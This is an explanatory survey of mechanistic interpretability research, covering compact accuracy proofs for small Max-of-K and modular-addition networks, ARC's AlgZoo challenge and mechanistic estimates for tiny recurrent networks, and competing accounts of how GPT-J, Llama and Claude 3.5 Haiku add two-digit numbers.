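In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out a network's algorithm and then used it to prove how accurate the network is. The network's task, Max-of-K, is to return the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, the numbers run from 0 to 63 and K is 4, the largest value for which it was feasible to try every input. The network is a one-layer transformer with one attention head, no MLP, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 8,320 weights in total. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points,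 and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

In their account, the head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the logits. On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 when the attended number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. For the list 17, 3, 18, 5, the head gives 77% of its attention to 18, 23% to 17 and almost none to 3 and 5. If the head copies perfectly, 18 gets the highest logit.

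The hardest lists contain several copies of the second-largest number. With three 17s and one 18, the 18 gets 53% of the attention and the network still answers correctly. With four 17s, the 18 would get only 46% and the network would answer incorrectly, so a network for lists of five would need a steeper rise.

The evidence comes from multiplying the weights together to form tables, much as the D-RASP translation does. One table gives the attention score for each combination of last number and attended number. If the score depended only on the attended number, this table would have rank 1. In the trained networks it is close to rank 1, with a largest singular value about 620 times the second largest. A second table gives the effect of each attended number on each logit. For numbers above about 6, the largest effect is on the number's own logit. Setting the position-dependent part of the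 attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order of the numbers hardly matters.

### Fewer cases to check

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the account of the algorithm is mistaken, the percentage may therefore be too low to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

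The brute-force program finds the network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, which takes an estimated 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The next proof uses only the fact that the logits are the sum of two contributions, one from the attention head and one directly from the last number. Suppose the list is 10, 7, 30, 12 and the wrong answer is 25. The head computes a weighted average, so whether 25 beats 30 depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list. If the term for 10 favours 25 at least as much as the term for 7 does, then replacing the 7 with another 10 can't hurt 25, so if 25 beats 30 on the original list, it also beats 30 on 10, 10, 30, 12. Otherwise, the same is true of 7, 7, 30, 12. This reasoning applies to every wrong answer, so a network that is right about both of these lists must also be right about 10, 7, 30, 12.

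This reasoning ignores order, so the program allows for the small effect of order by assuming the worst case. It then has to check only about 180,000 combinations of a largest number, a last number, a filler and a count of fillers, and it can look up most of what it needs in tables computed beforehand. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the amount of computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. On average it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The network also gets another 4.6% of lists right, but the proof doesn't cover them.

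Sub-cubic proofs use the account of the algorithm to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. Since attention depends almost entirely on the attended number, the program can group all fillers well below the largest number and assume the worst copying error that any of them causes. It also calculates the worst case for the last number's direct contribution once, rather than for every possible largest number.

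Adding up the worst case for each part gives too low a bound when the parts cannot be at their worst together. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts. The first is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and the second is 10 or 11 in case A and 0 or 1 in case B. The lead is never below 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues move the second part's average in each case, 10.5 in A and 0.5 in B, into the first part. The first part is then 10.5 in both cases, the second is at worst −0.5, and the minimums add up to 10. The sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 70.2% on average with this trick and 34.9% without it.

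| Proof | Cost grows as | Estimated operations | Average guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³·k² | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²·k² + v²·d | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, rank-1 attention scores | v²·k² + v·d² + v²·d | 4.2 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention and direct contribution | v²·k² + v·d + v²·d | 2.1 million | 28.3% |

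Here v is the vocabulary size (64), k the length of the list (4) and d the number of coordinates (32). Apart from constant factors, brute force takes 64⁵ × 4 × 32 operations, or about 137 billion. The cubic proof takes 64³ × 4², or about 4.2 million, and the sub-cubic proof takes 64² × (4² + 32), or about 197,000. The gaps widen for longer lists. Going from four numbers to five multiplies the number of operations by 80 for brute force, 1.6 for the cubic proof and 1.2 for the sub-cubic proof.

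The last two rows of the table show the limits of the method. Replacing the attention scores with a rank-1 approximation doesn't reduce the computation at this size, partly because the program still has to multiply out the whole copying table. Gross and colleagues found no shorter description of how the head copies. Cruder bounds on an approximation's error can also greatly weaken the guarantee. One such bound, applied to the direct contribution, reduced it to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

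### Proof length and tightness as measures of understanding

Brute force gives a network's exact accuracy without explaining how the network works, and stating that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues propose to judge an explanation by how much it improves on these extremes. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee or a higher guarantee from a proof of the same length.

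They tested this idea with 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic, and also checked the approach on 604 networks trained for other values of K. For each strategy, they estimated how many numbers the proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 logits on each of the 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, roughly the number of entries in its tables. The sub-cubic proofs leave about 4,000 to 8,000. Proofs with fewer unexplained numbers tended to be shorter.

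At a fixed length, more faithful proofs also tended to give higher guarantees. Among sub-cubic proofs that treat the table of attention scores as rank 1, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose table was closer to rank 1. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one task and from proofs that one team designed. The guarantee also depends on how the proof is written, since the averaging trick alone doubled it.

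A common test of an explanation is to run the network with the unexplained parts removed or replaced by averages, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. A proof in effect assumes those parts take their worst possible values. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four methods of interpretability against criteria from the philosophy of science. They judge compact proofs promising because the proofs take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for group operations. The comparison does not show whether anyone can write such proofs for large networks.

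### Small errors that compound

The greatest obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is the part of a network that looks like noise. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: the embeddings, Q, the transpose of K and the embeddings again. Multiplying them out and then approximating the result leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix first, without multiplying them out in full, would take less computation. But when Gross and colleagues bounded the four errors separately and assumed that they combine in the worst way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

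A rough calculation shows why worst-case bounds are so loose. Each entry of a matrix product here is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are random errors of size 1, positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7. A worst-case bound has to allow for all 32 having the same sign, which gives a sum of 32. Each multiplication therefore makes the bound about 5.7 times too large, and three make it about 180 times too large. With 1,600 coordinates instead of 32, the factor for each multiplication would be 40.

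A proof could avoid this pessimism if it included a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens, without a worst-case guarantee.

### Networks with MLPs

Wu and colleagues' proofs for rearrangements of five objects handle errors differently. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows their account exactly. The account is symmetric, so the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, and one run of the idealised network is enough to find that margin. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the real network's answer to an input as correct if the margin exceeds that bound. These networks have only one hidden layer, which limits how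 much errors can compound.

For modular addition, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the MLP in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had established that this MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint, but they did so by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues found out how the rectifiers do it. For each key frequency, a hidden unit responds to the sum a + b with a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its effect on the logit of candidate c is a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the hidden units is like adding up narrow rectangles under a curve. The exact area under that curve, with φ running over a full circle, is the score the network needs, up to a constant:

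∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

The slope of the curve has a known limit, which limits how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area. A program can compute this second limit from the weights without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. For the four key frequencies of the main network, it proves that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the typical size of the exact result. The actual error is 3% to 5%, so the proven limit is more than ten times too high. The proof covers only the MLP's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network. Of 151 networks trained in the same way, 100 had the same main frequency going into and out of every hidden unit, as the explanation requires.

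The analysis also explained a puzzle about the Pizza, which was that the logits of the main network as a whole fit the Clock's formula better (98% of the variance explained) than the Pizza's (86%). Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency in most hidden units. This second wave raises the correct answer's logit when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza is weakest.

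### A first attempt on a language model

In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main bottleneck and proposes a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers from a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof bounds the model's loss on a set of texts. Unlike helpfulness, this loss has an exact definition. Running the model on all the texts would give the exact loss, so the proof is informative about the model only if it takes less computation than that.

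The method bounds the model's error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous error multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer introduces. If every layer could triple the previous error and added 0.1, the bound after four layers would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 2.7 = 4.0.

Part of the new error in an MLP layer arises when several features affect the same hidden unit, because a rectifier's output for a sum of inputs generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each input. The proof keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and treats the others as error. In the main experiments, on a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total input from features to a hidden unit. A training penalty on the other features raised this to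 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each hidden unit of the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered there, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But even with all features kept, reconstructions recovered only 13% of an MLP's contribution in the last layer, compared with over 90% in the first. The recipe gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer, but the errors for the whole model are still too large for it to guarantee anything.

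## Tiny networks that find the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, supported the work on proofs for the Max-of-K networks, as it reports in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). ARC's own research aims to produce estimates, which can be too high or too low but, unlike those proofs, don't have to assume the worst case.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases for such estimates. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on four families of algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 weights, without success.

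### The task and the equations

ARC has spent most of its time on the *second argmax*, the task of returning the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.4, 0.9, the answer is 2, counting positions from 0. The numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The networks are recurrent. For a list of n numbers x₀, x₁, …, the column h of d hidden units changes as follows:

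h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(R·hₜ + w·xₜ)

logits = C·hₙ

Here w holds d weights, R is a d × d matrix and C is an n × d matrix, so the network has d + d² + nd weights. Its answer is the position with the highest logit.

| Hidden units (d) | Length of list (n) | Weights | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

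### Mechanistic estimates

A *mechanistic estimate* is an estimate of a network's accuracy, or any other average, deduced from the weights and the input distribution instead of extrapolated from a sample.

The first maximum network, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), is a simple example when x and y are independent standard normal variables. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. The difference x − y has standard deviation √2, so the first unit averages 0.564. The other two units have equal averages, which cancel. The network's average output is therefore 0.564, and in this case the estimate is exact. Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 1%.

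ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that reads n bits. Suppose a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, assuming the tested inputs are typical. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects the tested inputs with the rest. It can rise to 1 only if someone supplies a structural reason why the network always returns 1.

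ARC judges these estimates by their mean squared error for a given amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate averages at least as well as sampling does in the same time. An explanation could include the answer to any single question, so the conjecture requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

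ARC's main practical interest is in rare events. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing a single catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately from about a million samples and multiply the three.

### Six regions in the 10-weight network

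For lists of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC first rescales the hidden units, without changing the outputs, so that the two input weights become +1 and −1. The recurrent matrix then has the rows (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1.

After the first number, the hidden units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is active. What they hold after the second number depends on the sign of x₀ and on how x₁ compares with it. Let Δ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. It equals v times the second unit minus u times the first, where u and v are positive combinations of the output weights. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₁ is smaller than x₀ and negative when x₁ is larger. Working through the cases gives six regions:

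| Region | Active units | Δ | Sign of Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ < p·x₀ | second | v·(r·x₀ − x₁) | positive, correct |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | (up + vr)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ | depends on the weights |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ > r·x₀ | first | −u·(x₁ − p·x₀) | negative, correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ > s·x₀ | first | −u·(x₁ − q·x₀) | negative, correct |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | both | (uq + vs)·x₀ − (u + v)·x₁ | depends on the weights |
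| x₀ < 0, x₁ < q·x₀ | second | v·(s·x₀ − x₁) | positive, correct |

In four of the regions, the ranges of p, q, r and s alone determine the sign of Δ. In the top row, for example, x₁ < p·x₀ ≤ x₀ ≤ r·x₀, so Δ is positive.

The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. Δ changes sign on exactly that line only if x₀ and x₁ have equal coefficients. In the trained network the coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048, so the border between the two answers tilts away from the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the network errs on a fraction (2/4,096)/2π of inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating the rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands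 of runs.

The analysis also shows how to build a better network by hand. Setting p, q, r and s to exactly 1 removes the two doubtful regions, and with output weights of +1 and −1 the network is always right.

ARC has a stricter test for full understanding, which it calls *surprise accounting*. Every check that could have come out differently adds some bits of surprise, with one bit for an even chance. The signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent weights contribute 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four safe regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it thinks 40 plausibly meets this standard. Four of the bits appear to be counted twice, since the comparisons in the safe regions follow from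 the sizes of the recurrent weights. ARC gives no independent count of the bits that training supplied, so that side of the comparison is less certain.

### From 10 weights to 32

Checking regions one by one does not scale, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. ARC considers it inadequate even for the network with four hidden units that takes lists of three numbers. ARC's analysis of this network is broadly similar but uses approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately.

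In the 10-weight network, if p equalled s, q equalled r and u equalled v, changing the signs of both inputs would turn the top three regions in the table into the bottom three and reverse the answer. With this symmetry, checking three regions would be enough. When a symmetry holds only approximately, using it saves computation but introduces an error.

*AlgZoo* refers readers to separate notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton for the details. Hilton's notes contain two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC tested the method by adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the resulting networks. The method roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the 10-weight network,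 but the analysis did lead to a hand-built network that is 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

### What ARC found in the 432-weight network

The largest of the three networks has 16 rectifiers and uses them ten times per list. That allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, though many may never occur. ARC therefore looked for hidden units whose values it could describe.

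It found a nearly separate circuit in units 2 and 4, numbered from 0. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. Their sum is therefore the largest number so far (or 0 if all were negative). On the list 0.5, 1.4, 0.9, unit 2 takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1.4, and unit 4 takes the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.

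Units 6 and 7 read from this circuit. Unit 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one, which is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 at the end of this list. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the next-to-last number. Without 1.4, the largest number is 0.9, so unit 6 holds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Unit 1 leaves out the third-from-last number.

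ARC extended this idea to hand-build a network that computes a "leave-one-out" maximum for all ten positions. This network is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units and the trained network has only 16. ARC explained five of the trained units, but did not explain how the approximations for those five combine to produce errors. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units with units in the hand-built network.

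ARC consequently has no adequate mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. An estimate of 10%, based only on there being ten possible answers, is 85 percentage points too low. Testing the network on 1,000 random lists gives an estimate that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points and takes roughly 2.9 million multiplications. ARC has publicly challenged researchers to match sampling's performance with a mechanistic estimate, and would regard a solution as a major research breakthrough.

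### Attempts by readers

Two readers replied with partial explanations. One found that the recurrent inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 were close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% for some subsets of the data. This is a good description of what those four units hold, but it doesn't cover most of the other units or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, and it includes no estimate of accuracy.

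Martin Keane found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and that the network was right every time if all numbers except the two largest were set to zero. In Keane's account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output matrix converts its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

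In another reply, someone asked whether Keane could use this to estimate accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane responded with a calculation that fixes which rectifiers are active at each step. This reduces the whole run to a linear operation for each pair of positions, which is much easier to analyse.

This calculation still does not meet ARC's standard. It uses only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no errors when the others are zero, so an accuracy estimate based on it would presumably be close to 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. Sampling about 20 lists typically gives an equally good estimate. To explain the errors, Keane would have to include the effect of the other eight numbers.

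No solution to the challenge, by people or by AI systems, appears to have been published by October 2026.

### Success on larger networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with much larger, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method describes the activations in each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution. It then calculates how each matrix multiplication and rectifier changes these quantities.

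The method outperformed sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units (about 328,000 weights), over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also prove that, when polynomials replace the rectifiers, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same small error, by a factor proportional to the network's width.

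The method depends on the networks being wide and shallow. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers of n units, the squared error from using cumulants up to order K shrinks at least as fast as (L/n)^K. For K = 4, (L/n)^K is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for their networks. Treating the ten steps of the 432-weight network as layers of 16 units gives about 0.15, so the higher cumulants would hardly help.

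Recurrent networks also reuse the same weights at every step. ARC thinks this makes even random recurrent networks much harder to estimate than MLPs, because interesting structure is more likely to arise by chance. Training adds further structure, which the method for random weights does not account for.

### Reasons for starting small

ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. If researchers cannot fully explain a few hundred weights that do one such task, they are unlikely to fully explain billions of weights that do this and much else. ARC hopes that AlgZoo will lead to better methods or at least show how hard the problem is. (Whether full explanation is a sensible goal at all is a wider dispute.)

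One objection is that tiny networks may be harder to describe in words than large ones. Training rewards low loss, not tidiness, and 16 hidden units leave little room for each step of an algorithm to have its own unit. ARC's findings fit this, since its readable solution needs 22 units and most units in the trained network are densely connected.

A transformer that Stephen Casper set as a puzzle in 2023 supports the same conclusion. Casper trained it on labels produced by a secret function and asked for the function. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network assigns labels, but argued that it had never learned the function and that recovering the function was therefore intractable. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Casper marked the puzzle "solved" with an asterisk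 because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had not found pseudocode for the function.

These cases show that small networks can be hard to describe simply, but they don't show that large ones are easier. The modular addition networks were also small, and they could be described with a few cosines.

The objection also has less force against ARC's own aim. ARC expects that the full explanation of a network may be as long as its weights and just as incomprehensible to people, and it wants an algorithm to calculate the estimate from that explanation. A successful estimate would show how often a network is right without giving people an algorithmic description they could follow. ARC itself says its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps isn't "interpretability".

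## How pretrained language models add two numbers

Unlike the networks in the preceding sections, which each learned a single task, a pretrained language model learns to add from general text and uses the same weights for everything else it does. Small sums are still a good place to look for an algorithm inside such a model, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three groups published accounts of how language models add small numbers that seem at first to disagree.

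### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with roughly 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-J gave the right answer to 80.5% of the 10,000 sums, Pythia to 77.2% and Llama to 98.0%. Each model treats every number in these sums as one token, so it produces the answer in one forward pass.

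They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the residual stream after the first layer. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers below 100, one direction in the residual stream also grew steadily with the number. They combined these findings, and a wave of period 100, in one formula:

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100))

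The nine values in the bracket are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix C, fitted by regression, converts them into activations. With only a single period of ten, the formula would describe an ordinary helix that rises as the number increases and makes a full turn every ten numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching it into the model's activations, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. If a researcher runs GPT-J on 20 + 59 but replaces the activations for 20 with those for 36, the logit of 95 should rise, because 36 + 59 = 95. On average, patching in the real activations raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the most sensitive layer. Patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A nine-dimensional summary of the activations, computed without any theory of what they represent, raised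 it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

The helix did less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix had 66% of the effect of the real activations, and the theory-free summary did better. GPT-J's representation of numbers therefore probably contains more than the helix, although addition depends mainly on the helix.

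Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock, the algorithm from the modular addition networks:

1. The early layers represent each number as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

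For 36 + 59, adding the angles on each circle gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The part of the helix that rises with the number can rule out 195. If the four circles count equally and a candidate's score on each is the cosine of its angle from the sum, 95 scores 4 in total. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only about 1.1, but 85 and 105 score about 3.8, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large.

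Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected missed carries as the explanation for these errors, although a missed carry would also make an answer 10 too small. They did so because sums that require a carry were not significantly more common among these errors than among GPT-J's other errors.

The third step is the weakest part of the account. Like Nanda and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that the trigonometric identities require. But they found that 4,587 hidden units, about 1% of the total, were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the test sums. When they replaced the inputs to these units with fitted sums of waves, the model kept about three quarters of that performance. In Llama, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. Unlike GPT-J's MLPs, Llama's multiply two intermediate results together.

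### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They concluded that the models rely on many simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than running a general algorithm or recalling memorised sums.

They first located a circuit for arithmetic by patching one component at a time. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs there produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit reproduced 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the middle and late MLPs, 200 hidden units per layer were enough for each of the four operations, or 3,200 across 16 layers.

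They then plotted when each of these units is active. One unit is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this narrows the answer to 31 candidates. A second rule that favoured results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further rules could pick out 158. Some units respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance by activating when it is even. Many of these pass information to later layers without promoting an answer directly.

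To classify the units automatically, Nikankin and colleagues listed types of rule that they had seen in the plots. For each unit, they compared the problems on which it contributed most with the problems to which each rule applies. If the overlap exceeded 60%, they assigned the rule to the unit. They found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 units. Most of the units therefore have a recognisable pattern, but with a 60% threshold the rules can be quite rough descriptions of what the units do.

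Nikankin and colleagues used two kinds of ablation to test whether the rules matter. First, they switched off all the units for one rule. Accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. With one rule switched off, other rules still support the correct answer. In the second test, they switched off units from all the rules that apply to a particular problem. In Pythia, removing 25 units per layer in this way reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic units reduced it far less.

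The account is less successful at explaining errors. More units were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. The units' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was only slightly lower on the problems the model got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia at earlier stages of training. The rules accumulated gradually, and there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, as happens in grokking.

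### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

The third account comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. A single hidden unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so instead of working with hidden units directly, the researchers trained an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. As in a crosscoder, only a few of the transcoder's features are active at a time, which makes them easier to label. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each token.

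Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, which only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the two models' most likely next tokens matched in about 50% of tests, excluding tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. For Haiku, the transcoder's average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but because this is true by construction, it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

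Once these quantities are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later one, the arrow between them has a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them. They can typically remove about 90% of the nodes and still account for 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

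The graphs have two large gaps. Error terms have no incoming arrows and no interpretation, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one graph for a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also don't show why an attention head attends to a particular token, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For an induction head, this leaves out the interesting part, which is the search for the earlier match.

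A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it by intervening on the original model. The graph's predictions were reasonably accurate for the next layer but became much worse over many layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

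### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

One of the successes is the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In simplified form, its graph has two main paths:

- *Rough size.* Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

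The only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of the rough estimate, 92, is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. (The fuller graph has a third path of intermediate precision.) If the estimate had been below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. An error in the rough path would therefore produce an answer off by 10, which is also the most common kind of error in GPT-J.

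The feature for "6 plus 9" acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be too. So no feature can respond in a single step to all the pairs that add up to 5 and only those pairs. A feature for the sum 5 has to combine the outputs of earlier features that each respond to particular pairs.

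Interventions on Haiku largely confirmed the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path, left the rough-size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected if both last digits had been 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

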